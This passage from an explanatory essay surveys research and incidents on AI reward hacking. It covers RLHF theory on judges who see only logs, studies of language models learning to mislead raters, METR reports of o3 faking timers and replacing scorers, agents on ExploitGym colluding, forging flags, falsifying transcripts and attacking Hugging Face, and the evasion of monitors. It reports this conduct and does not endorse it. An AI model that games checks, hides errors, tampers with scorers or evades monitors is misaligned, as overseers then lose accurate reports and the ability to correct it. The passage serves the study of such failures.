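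He doesn't prove this, and the conclusion is about perfect maximisation, which no real system achieves. But the systematic error of a judge who doesn't see everything that happened is simple enough to analyse mathematically. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses it for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots. In RLHF, people compare pairs of things the AI did and choose the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the AI then trains to get high scores from it.

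Let G be the total true reward for everything that happens in one attempt at a task, which is called the *return*. A common assumption is that a judge who sees two attempts prefers the first with probability

> P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(G₁ − G₂)))

where β measures how reliable the judge is. If β is 1 and the first attempt is better by 2, the judge chooses it about 88% of the time. Since each probability corresponds to exactly one difference in returns, anyone who knew the exact probabilities for all pairs could work out every return, up to a constant added to all of them. The constant doesn't affect which behaviour is best. A judge who sees everything therefore provides enough information, even though any single choice may be wrong.

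Lang and colleagues change the setup only by limiting the judge to a log. The judge forms a belief about what probably happened and compares the returns it expects given that belief. If the designers run standard RLHF without accounting for this, the reward model learns how good each attempt *looks* to the judge, and training teaches the AI to look good.

In their main example, an AI agent installs drivers for a graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The agent can log errors in the normal way or add an instruction that discards them. If it discards the error from a failed installation, the log is the same as if it had stopped after installing the drivers. Suppose the judge thinks each explanation of such a log is equally likely and slightly dislikes hidden errors. The returns are then as follows.

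| What happens after the drivers are installed | What the log contains | True return | Judge's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stops | Drivers installed | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA installs | Drivers and CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA fails and the error appears | Drivers installed, CUDA error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails and the agent hides the error | Drivers installed | −5 | −2 |

The judge's estimate for the ambiguous log is −2, halfway between 1 and −5. If the CUDA installation works half the time, trying it with normal logging has an average return of 3.5, which the judge estimates correctly. Trying it while hiding any error has a true average return of 3, but the judge's estimates average 4.5. Standard RLHF therefore trains the agent to hide its errors.

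This judge already thinks there is a 50% chance that the log conceals a failure, but with these numbers they would have to be more than five-sixths sure before the agent did better by being open. When Lang and colleagues trained agents in simulation with various levels of suspicion and of dislike for hidden errors, the agents switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the calculation predicted.

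The result depends on the judge's belief staying the same while the agent changes. If the agent always hides its errors, every such log comes from a hidden failure, and a judge who realised this would rate it −5, so hiding the error would look worse than showing it. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that the judge's ratings match reality on average if the judge knows the agent's exact policy and how the environment works, and reasons perfectly. They consider these conditions unrealistic, but the proof implies that a limited view does harm only when the judge also has mistaken expectations about what the agent does unobserved.

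### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A judge can overestimate or underestimate an attempt. Let E⁺ be the average overestimate under a given policy, counting attempts that the judge doesn't overestimate as zero, and let E⁻ be the average underestimate. Lang and colleagues use these to define two ways a policy can go wrong compared with a truly optimal one.

In *deceptive inflation*, the agent increases E⁺ and looks better as a result. Hiding the CUDA errors is an example, because it raises E⁺ from 0 to 1.5. In *overjustification*, the agent decreases E⁻ but achieves less. For example, a PhD student might spend an entire one-hour meeting with their supervisor proving how hard they worked last week, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

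Making the judge more suspicious reduces deception in the CUDA task, but it can cause overjustification. Suppose that the installation works only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers, for a return of 1. Suppose also that when a log doesn't mention CUDA, the judge is 90% sure that the agent is hiding a failure. The judge then estimates the return from stopping at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with full logging has an average return of −2.5, which the judge estimates correctly because the log shows everything that happens. Standard RLHF therefore trains the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding a failure.

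Theorem 4.5 connects the two definitions for cases where each state always produces the same observation. If one policy looks best to the judge but isn't truly optimal, and another is truly optimal but doesn't look best, then the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The reason is a matter of bookkeeping. Let J be the true average return of a policy and J_obs the return that the judge sees in it. The difference between them is the judge's average error:

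> J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

Changing from the truly optimal policy to the one that looks best raises J_obs and lowers J, so E⁺ − E⁻ must increase. This requires either an increase in E⁺, which is deceptive inflation, or a decrease in E⁻, which is overjustification, or both.

The theorem classifies the failures of RLHF but doesn't predict how often they occur. It doesn't apply if the policy that looks best is also truly optimal. An agent's behaviour counts as "deceptive" here, whatever the agent intends, if it makes the judge overestimate the agent and this improves the agent's apparent performance. This has happened with language models whose raters had little time.

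### What unlimited feedback can settle

Standard RLHF fails in these examples partly because it assumes the judge sees everything. The designers could instead account for the judge's limited view. If they knew exactly what the judge believes after seeing each log and had unlimited comparisons, they could look for a return function that explains the judge's choices given those beliefs.

According to Theorem 5.2, this determines the true return function G only up to a constant and what Lang and colleagues call the *ambiguity*. A return function G̃ fits all the feedback exactly when

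> G̃ = G + G′ + c

where c is a constant and G′ belongs to the ambiguity. To belong to it, a change G′ has to meet two conditions. For every log, it must average out to zero over the things that the judge thinks might have happened. It must also be possible to produce it by assigning a reward to each state and adding up the rewards over the attempt. In the notation of linear algebra, the ambiguity is ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**, where **B** turns returns into the judge's estimates and **Γ** turns rewards for states into returns.

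In the CUDA task, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. If the judge thinks the two cases are equally likely, the feedback depends only on the average of their values. Adding 100 to the value of success with error messages off and subtracting 100 from the value of success with them on wouldn't change any of the judge's choices. A reward model could therefore fit unlimited feedback perfectly and still train the agent to switch off error messages every time.

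Another task does not have this ambiguity. An agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, an add-on for numerical work. By default, NumPy's installer writes to the log only if it fails, so a successful installation produces the same log as stopping after Python. The agent can also choose a longer log that confirms success, but the judge dislikes reading it. Standard RLHF goes wrong here too. If the judge is trusting, the agent learns to skip NumPy and let the judge assume it is installed. If the judge is sceptical, the agent learns to produce the long log.

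The judge can't tell a quiet success from stopping after installing Python, so the feedback for that log again gives only an average of two values. This time, though, the designers can work out one of them from other logs. The judge can recognise an agent that does nothing, one that fails to install NumPy without first installing Python, and one that fails after installing Python. Comparing the first two shows how much worse a failure is than doing nothing. Adding that difference to the value of failing after installing Python gives the value of stopping after installing Python, and the value of a quiet success then follows from the average.

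This is an exception to the idea that training on readings can only teach an AI to value readings. The judge can't tell whether an attempt stopped early or succeeded quietly, but the judge's choices contain enough information to value each outcome correctly. The judge doesn't need to know which happened, because the agent has that information. This works only if the value of an attempt is the sum of fixed values for its states and the designers know what the judge believes.

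### Taking the judge's view into account

Lang and colleagues tested the idea in a small simulation with both tasks. They replaced the human with a formula that gives the exact probability of each choice. They then trained one reward model in the standard way and another that accounted for the human's beliefs, and computed the best policy for each.

| Task | Chance that the installation works | Judge's belief about the ambiguous log | Standard RLHF | RLHF with the judge's view modelled |
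|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% likely to conceal a failure | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% likely to conceal a failure | Tries CUDA with full logging | Stops after the drivers (optimal) |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% likely to mean a quiet success | Skips NumPy | Installs NumPy quietly (optimal) |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% likely to mean a quiet success | Produces the long log | Installs NumPy quietly (optimal) |

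Modelling the judge's view led to the optimal policy in three of the four cases, while standard RLHF led to it in none. But the theory guarantees success only in the NumPy task. The CUDA task is ambiguous in both versions, and Lang and colleagues attribute the good result in one of them to luck. The simulation is a check on the mathematics, with about seven states and a judge whose beliefs the researchers specified, so it isn't evidence that anyone could do the same with real people.

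In practice, designers would know a judge's beliefs only roughly. Theorem 5.4 shows that if there is no ambiguity, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs lead to only small errors in the inferred returns. How small depends on the task, and the guarantee gets weaker as the task gets closer to being ambiguous. If there is ambiguity, modelling the judge can lead to worse behaviour than simply trying to look good. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which this happens for some return functions that fit all the feedback.

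A further difficulty is that nobody forms a probability for every possible sequence of events on a computer. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes beliefs in terms of *features*, such as whether a robot hand grasped a ball. Each feature has a value to the judge, and each observation makes the judge believe certain features are present to certain degrees. If the judge praises a video because they wrongly think the hand grasped the ball, the designers should credit grasping the ball, not what the hand really did.

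The ambiguity vanishes if the judge's beliefs vary enough across the observations, a condition Lang and Forré call *completeness*. Suppose a robot can grasp a ball and can keep a table clear, but the judge always believes it did both or neither. The designers can then learn only the combined value of the two from the judge's ratings. If some videos make the judge believe the robot did just one of them, the designers can work out each value separately. This works even if the judge is wrong about every video, as long as the designers know what the judge believed.

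That condition is hard to meet, because designers don't have a list of the features that people care about. Lang and Forré show that designers can instead use a broader model of the judge's beliefs, provided that it is complete and can represent everything the correct model can. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, which might include the features that people use. The proposal is preliminary and has no experiments behind it, and it relies on one AI model to describe what people believe about another model's behaviour.

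All this work assumes that the agent itself sees the full state. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) drops that assumption. A reward model that scores only the current observation has to give the same score to two situations that look alike now but came about differently, such as a closed oven with a cake inside and a closed oven without one. A model that keeps a running estimate of the hidden state can take into account whether anyone put a cake in. Whether its scores are more accurate depends on how good those estimates are and how much preference data there is.

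### Scores that never mislead

The results so far concern what a learner can find out about true reward. Designers might settle for an imperfect score that is *unhackable*, meaning that no change of policy raises the score while lowering the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two theorems about such scores that Joar Skalse and others published in 2022.

The first theorem applies when the agent can vary its behaviour freely, for instance by making any action slightly more or less likely. The only unhackable scores are then trivial ones, which rate all policies equally, and those that rank policies in exactly the same order as the true reward. An imperfect but useful score can therefore always be hacked. The second theorem applies when the agent has only a finite set of policies. Under a mild condition, there is then always an unhackable score that is neither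 trivial nor equivalent to the true reward, but finding it may require knowing the true reward.

The 2026 paper extends the theory to agents that plan with a learned model of their environment, as the AI in the vault does when it predicts camera footage. It proves a similar impossibility result for imperfect models, but there is no matching guarantee for finite menus. Like Theorem 11, the result shows only what can happen. If a score is hackable, at least one change of policy raises it and lowers the true reward, but training may not find that change, and the loss may be small.

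*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) goes further and calls reward hacking "a structural inevitability" whenever an evaluation measures fewer aspects of quality than people care about. The argument draws on economics, where Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom proved in 1991 that workers with several tasks shift their effort towards the ones their employer can easily measure. A call-centre worker paid by the call, for example, has a reason to rush the callers. The paper also claims that the problem gets worse without limit as AI agents get more tools, because the aspects of quality grow with the number of tool combinations, while the checks grow only with the number of tools. Ten tools can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190, so doubling the number of checks wouldn't keep up.

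That growth rate is an assumption, and many combinations of tools may never matter. Neglecting something that nobody measures is also different from faking a measurement, and usually much less dangerous. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, warns against combining such different behaviours into a single rate. It cites a benchmark on which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in its tasks 0.6% of the time, while R1-Zero, a version with additional reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time. The comparison is only suggestive, since it involves one family of models and one set of tasks, but both rates are far below what the worst-case theorems allow.

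## Cases in which trained systems faked their measurements

The theorems show that training on readings can go wrong, and the vault example, with its invented numbers, shows how a search could end in a fake. Whether this happens in real training is an empirical question. For about ten years, researchers have reported cases of trained systems faking their measurements, first in video games and simulated robots, and more recently in commercial language models.

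### A hand and a boat

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used RLHF to train simulated robots, with people comparing pairs of short video clips. This often worked. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour.

For another task, the designers wanted a robot to grasp an object. In the clips it seemed to do so, but it had only put its hand between the camera and the object. The camera worked correctly, but the scene was staged. A flat image doesn't show depth, so a hand in front of an object can look the same as a hand around it. OpenAI doesn't explain how anyone noticed, though a simulator stores the true position of everything in it, so the researchers didn't have to rely on the picture. They added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge distance, which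 ruled out this particular fake.

The boat race that Everitt and colleagues cite went wrong in a different way. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how researchers wanted an agent to finish the race, assumed that the game's score would reflect this, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing. Their agent instead circled in a lagoon, catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, yet it outscored human players on average. Someone who saw only the score would have thought it raced better than people, but a few seconds of video were enough to show that it wasn't racing.

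The boat-racing agent really did hit the targets it earned points for, so it didn't fake anything. DeepMind (2020) traces the problem to those points, which were meant to make the race easier to learn but made going in circles the best policy. More training would therefore only have made the boat circle more reliably. With the robot hand, a real grasp would presumably have looked at least as good to the human evaluators as a false one, so more training might have produced a real grasp.

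### Raters with three minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training on human approval makes language models better at fooling people who are trying to catch their mistakes. Researchers in many earlier experiments had provoked the deception, for instance by telling a model to mislead people or by designing a reward that was easy to exploit. Wen and colleagues wanted to see whether deception would arise without such provocation.

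In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The program counted as correct if it passed a full set of tests, 34 on average.

The training rewards were easier to obtain and less accurate. For the questions, one reward model was trained on people's ratings of similar answers and arguments, and another on data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two chatbots' replies. For the programs, the reward depended only on the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people check programs with a few simple tests of their own.

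Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and they didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after its training.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong outputs approved, before and after training |
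|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely changed. In the first row, the readers ended up with a higher error rate than a coin toss would have given. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it failed can't explain the increase.

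Before training, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Training also made the programs harder to read. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program. Yet the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote, none of which had been used in training. The evaluators could easily find the mistake in the earlier program.

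As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often, so the likely cause is the flawed reward rather than training itself. The evaluators also put at least as much effort into the trained model's programs, spending 558 seconds on each, compared with 540 seconds for the earlier model's.

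This is close to what the theory of partially informed judges predicts, except that these judges had all the information and lacked only time. The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, so the exact percentages may not apply to larger ones. The researchers could measure the deception because they already had the right answers. A developer who checks a few outputs by hand could be misled in the same way as the evaluators. A detector that reads a model's internal activity did little better than chance on these models, although it worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write bad code.

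### Altered clocks and scorers

For many tasks, a computer program does the scoring instead of a human judge. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scorer checked the program's answer and measured how long it took. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), o3's program copied an answer that the scorer had already worked out instead of doing the calculation. It also interfered with the timing so that the scorer couldn't measure the real running time. As a result, the readings showed a correct answer in almost no time.

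In another task, o3's program made the scorer treat any answer as a match. In a third, o3 replaced part of the scoring software so that it reported success on every problem. These are real counterparts of the vault program in which the protector overwrites the shine function, except that o3 came up with the tampering itself, while Roger and colleagues wrote theirs by hand.

METR found these cases by looking for impossibly high scores and then reading what the model had done. This doesn't work on pass-or-fail tasks, so for those METR had another AI model flag suspicious runs for people to review.

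METR found what it calls reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad collection of mostly software tasks, and in roughly 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 did it in every run. METR suggests that the rate may be higher on RE-Bench because the tasks are harder, or because o3 could read the whole scoring program, which makes it easier to find a way to fake the score. In the vault calculation, either would raise the proportion of good-looking plans that are fakes. METR adds that differences in the software around the model could also be responsible for the higher rate.

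o3 received no reward for its scores on METR's tests. METR infers that it had learned to cheat during training on similar tasks and carried the habit over. The results are therefore indirect evidence about premise 4, because they show what training left behind and not the search that produced it.

Unlike the boat agent, which had no concept of a race, o3 could tell that it was doing something its users didn't want. METR asked it ten times whether its plan for the graphics task followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On another task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When METR presented that task as helping scientists do research with real-world consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts, though METR thinks the model could probably tell that the story was contrived.

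People who took the same tests for money almost never cheated like this. METR knows of only one case, although a few people used simpler tricks such as starting the clock late. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, which separately tested five models in four scenarios, also found that o3 was the most likely to behave this way, and that it often did so after being told not to.

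METR considered most of what it saw annoying and fairly harmless. o3 usually described its tricks openly, and the resulting programs tended to fail in obvious ways.

### Tasks with no honest solution

An impossible task is the extreme case of the vault calculation, because no honest plan exists. This makes impossible tasks a good test for cheating, since any model that passes must have cheated.

*Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results from two tests of this kind. The tasks could not be passed honestly, but neither Mythos Preview nor an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, hacked more than half the time. On impossible coding problems, Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of the time, or 20.0% when the prompt discouraged it, while Opus 4.6's rates were 45.0% and 37.5%. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its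 screen, the rates were 13.3% and 3.8% for Mythos Preview and 24.0% and 31.6% for Opus 4.6, which hacked *more* when the prompt discouraged it.

In July 2026, OpenAI accidentally gave many agents impossible tasks. It was running them on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The flag is the reading, and the benchmark's developers wanted it to show hacking skill. But they hadn't realised that some of the weaknesses couldn't be used to break in.

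*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from messages and transcripts. The agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Some of them worked out how the benchmark generates its flags, so they could produce the right flag for any task without breaking into anything. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, says this happened within four hours.

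As far as the investigators know, those flags would have satisfied the scorer. But the agents had read the paper about the benchmark and wrongly expected the scorer to check their transcripts for how they had obtained the flags. They spent the next few days trying to get past this imaginary check. Some tried to swap the target program for one easier to break into, while others tried to tamper with the scorer or their own transcripts.

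By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

The check the agents expected resembles the record the vault's owners would need if a thief left a perfect replica of the diamond. The agents' response suggests that a strong search will also include attempts to fake a better instrument of this kind. But the record was much harder to fake than the flag. More than 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts the investigators examined contained false entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another, though all the examples they saw were small tests that were easy to notice. They found no sign that an agent had rewritten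 a stored transcript.

Greenblatt adds that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, because their efforts were aimed at an automated scorer. Most of the activity came from an unreleased model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent", and only about 5% came from the released GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to go through the data, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. Their findings about motives are therefore less certain than the message count.

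### Three time horizons for one model

Cheating can also ruin the measurements that people use to judge how capable AI has become. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When it tried to estimate this for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its early submissions to learn what was in a hidden set of tests.

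The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats those runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest. Counting a cheating run as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, but counting it as a failure may underrate the model, which might have been able to do the task honestly. Excluding the cheating runs removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Even the lowest figure could be too high if METR missed some cheating, since those runs would count as successes.

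METR doesn't consider any of the three figures reliable. It judged that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals, but based this on the long-term trend and on other test results that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

### Rates in late 2026

In early December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), the scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. The figures below come from the tracker and from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

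| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Newer models did not consistently cheat more in these results. Gemini 4 Neon, for instance, cheated about an eighth as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash. The wide range of cheating rates suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating, at least the kinds that testers know how to look for.

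Some of what Gray Swan counts as cheating doesn't involve a fake measurement. In one case Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams, and it deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. A reading of the free space would have been correct, but it would not have shown the harm to the other team.

Cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports results from CheatBench, a benchmark by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate at 11%, compared with its 4.1% in Gray Swan's test. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was next at 39%, followed by Gemini and DeepSeek models at 75% and Grok at 78%. Neither benchmark measures how often a model cheats in everyday use. Mantas Mazeika, one of the researchers behind CheatBench, told IT Brew that an instruction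 such as "Do your own work" can sometimes limit cheating, but that wasn't METR's experience with o3.

### From scorers to cameras

Almost all the cases from 2025 and 2026 involve a test, a clock or a scorer inside a computer. Forged pictures of the physical world are rare, and even the robot hand of 2017 was simulated. In the nearest recent example, Mazeika's team noticed that an agent doing freelance design work might use an image generator to fake a 3D rendering, so the client would get a picture of a model that didn't exist.

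One reason to expect more fakes in software is that an agent that writes code often works on the same machine as the program that scores it, and may be able to change the score with a few lines of text. To fake the diamond with a glass copy, an AI would need to obtain the copy and move it into place unnoticed. A cheating rate of 30% on programming tasks therefore doesn't imply a similar rate for a system that runs a building. The difference shrinks if the building's cameras send their footage through a computer that the system can alter, because the system could then change the footage without needing a glass copy.

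The fakes were also not deadly. The attack on Hugging Face was a serious intrusion into a real company, but it didn't endanger anyone's life. Premise 4, however, requires that strong optimisation reach *dangerous* look-alikes. The cases are good evidence that training can produce systems that search for fakes, but not that such systems prefer fakes that harm people.

### Estimating what nobody caught

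The known cases include only the fakes that someone caught, so they offer little reassurance about how many were missed. METR's comparison of its two detection methods gives a rough idea of how one might estimate that number.

METR used both methods on the same set of runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Looking for unusually high scores turned up three cases of reward hacking, and the AI monitor turned up four. Two cases were found both ways, so METR found five in all. The overlap can be used to estimate how many cases both methods missed, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging one catch and counting the tagged fish in the next. The monitor caught two of the three cases found from the scores. If it catches two-thirds of all cases, its total of four implies that there were six, so both methods missed one.

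The estimate is very uncertain because the numbers are so small, and it also assumes that the two methods miss different things. A careful fake would have an ordinary score and an innocent-looking transcript, so both methods would probably miss it. The estimate would then be too low, and the data would not show by how much. METR concludes only that its counts may be significant underestimates.

For the same reason, a falling rate is hard to interpret. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra got about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have misbehaved half as often, or in ways less likely to raise a flag. Astra's system card also warns that the model's awareness of being tested limits the results.

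Penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating discourages cheating, but it also favours cheating that the monitor can't see. The vault's owners have the same problem when they improve their cameras. METR cites experiments in which strong training pressure of this kind led models to get around the monitor. METR suggests using the monitor only to find weaknesses in the scorer, then fixing the scorer instead of punishing the model.

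In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR treats the model's open misbehaviour as partly reassuring. OpenAI had avoided training against the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before acting, so training put less pressure on the model to hide its intentions there. METR thinks that OpenAI, having noticed the cheating, would probably have noticed something worse. But METR says it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI's incident reports already included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR adds that outside testers can't settle the matter with the usual pre-release tests, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

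## When faking can be ruled out

Trained systems have faked clocks, scores and pictures, but control engineers and cryptographers have proved that some fakes are impossible or would almost certainly be detected. These results don't contradict the mirror proof, which allows every kind of corruption, because each assumes that the faker lacks something, such as access to most of the sensors, a secret, or enough computing power. The vault's owners therefore need to know what an AI that runs their building would lack.

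### Reports from other rooms

Everitt and colleagues call feedback *decoupled* if an agent can use it to learn about the reward of places other than the one it is in. For example, their shower robot could go to the kitchen and ask someone whether standing in the shower is useful.

In their model, an agent in state s receives a report, possibly blank, about the reward of a randomly chosen state s′. Whether the report can be false depends only on s. If s is honest, every report the agent receives there is true, but if s is corrupt, any of them may be false. As before, at most q states are corrupt, and none of the certified safe states is corrupt.

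According to Theorem 19, the agent can learn the true reward of every state in a finite expected time if each state s′ meets at least one of these conditions:

- the agent can observe the reward of s′ from a safe state, or
- the agent can observe it from more than 2q states.

The second condition works by majority vote. Suppose q is 2 and the agent gets reports on room A from five rooms. At most two reports are false, so at least three give the true reward, and the majority is right. With only four rooms, two might report a reward of 1 and the other two 0.1. Either pair could be corrupt, and collecting the same reports again wouldn't show which.

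Sometimes fewer than five reports are enough. If three rooms give the same report on room A, at least one of them is honest, so the report is true. But the agent needs five reports to be sure in advance that it will get an answer.

The proof has the agent wander at random until it has heard about every state from every place where it can. If there are |S| states and |A| actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average, this takes an expected time of at most

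> 4 × D × |A|^(2D) × |S|³

For ten rooms and ten actions, the upper limit is 400,000 steps if every room is one step away, and 80 million if some are two steps away. A sensible search would be much faster. Everitt and colleagues also prove that, under the same conditions, the average regret of a learner that aims for true reward falls to zero. Two false scores could ruin this same learner when it had to judge each room from inside.

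Ordinary reinforcement learning meets the conditions only if there is no corruption at all. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent watches a person who knows the true reward and infers the reward from their actions. Those actions mostly give information about places within easy reach, so there may be too few viewpoints. Everitt and colleagues construct a two-room case where the agent always misperceives the person's action in one room. The agent concludes that the person likes that room, so it stays there, and nothing it could observe from the other room would correct the mistake.

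They are more hopeful about agents that learn values from stories, since an agent can hear a story about any situation from almost anywhere. They also like the idea of people carefully evaluating situations while the agent is back in the lab, which could serve as a safe state. They expect agents that learn values from several sources to be safest, and point out that people do this too, learning from pleasure and pain, other people's example, stories and their parents' judgement.

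The theorem doesn't help if the source of the reports is wrong. If all the storytellers share a bias, every report the agent receives will reflect it, and the vote will be unanimous but wrong. The judge in the CUDA example misread an ambiguous log and would misread it in the lab too.

A staged scene causes the same problem. A good glass copy on the pedestal would look genuine from all five perfect cameras around it. To apply the theorem, the owners would have to count all five viewpoints as corrupt. With q = 5, they would need eleven viewpoints, including six from which the copy looks fake.

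### Attacks on fewer than half the sensors

Control engineers found almost the same limit for power grids, water networks and other systems that a computer runs from sensor readings. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, describe such a system with two equations:

> x(t+1) = A x(t)
>
> y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)

Here x is the state, a list of numbers such as pressures and flows, and A describes how it changes from one moment to the next. The readings y come from p sensors. C describes what the sensors would report without tampering, and e is what the attacker adds, which is zero for every sensor the attacker doesn't control. The attacker controls at most q sensors and can make them report anything by altering either the sensors or the links that carry their readings.

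The controller can work out the true state despite any such attack if and only if every two different states would, over time, give different honest readings on more than 2q sensors. To see why, suppose that only four sensors would give different honest readings in two states, and that the attacker can control two sensors. If the attacker falsifies two of the four in the first state and the other two in the second, all the readings can be identical in both states, as in the tied vote.

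No method can guarantee the right answer if an attacker can control at least half the sensors. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all systems can withstand attacks on fewer than half, so five sensors can withstand an attack on two, and ten can withstand an attack on four.

"Almost all" leaves out some ordinary cases. One example is a trolley that rolls along a rail at constant speed, with three position sensors and two speedometers. Two readings from a position sensor also reveal the speed, but a speedometer never reveals the position. Two trolleys at the same speed in different places would give different readings only on the three position sensors, so the system can withstand an attack on one sensor but not on two. Owners should therefore count only the sensors that would react to the thing they are worried about. If they are worried about a diamond, a thermometer in the corridor does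 not help show that it is still there.

*Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013) puts the condition another way. A system is *observable* if the controller could work out the system's state from genuine readings. To withstand an attack on s sensors, the system must remain observable after any 2s sensors are removed. Remaining observable after the removal of any s would be enough if the controller knew which sensors were under attack, but it doesn't.

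An attacker also has to make the false readings consistent with each other. In *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025), the controller calculates the state from many groups of sensors and compares the answers. It can find the true state under a weaker condition than the usual one, unless the attacker can make enough of the wrong answers agree. Wrong answers from sensors that break at random would rarely agree, but a single attacker could make them do so.

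These results assume that the controller knows A and C exactly and that the attacker doesn't move from one set of sensors to another. Fawzi and colleagues think the second assumption is realistic when taking over a sensor is slow compared with the calculation. The first assumption is harder to meet in a building full of people. The trolley equations describe only one trolley, so they don't cover the case where thieves put a second trolley on the rail and all the position sensors accurately track that one.

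Owners also need a reason to believe that the attacker controls fewer than half the sensors. Ten cameras that send their footage through one computer count as one sensor, because an attacker who controls that computer can fake all ten feeds. An AI that searches for good readings would have a strong reason to find that computer.

### Replayed readings and secret signals

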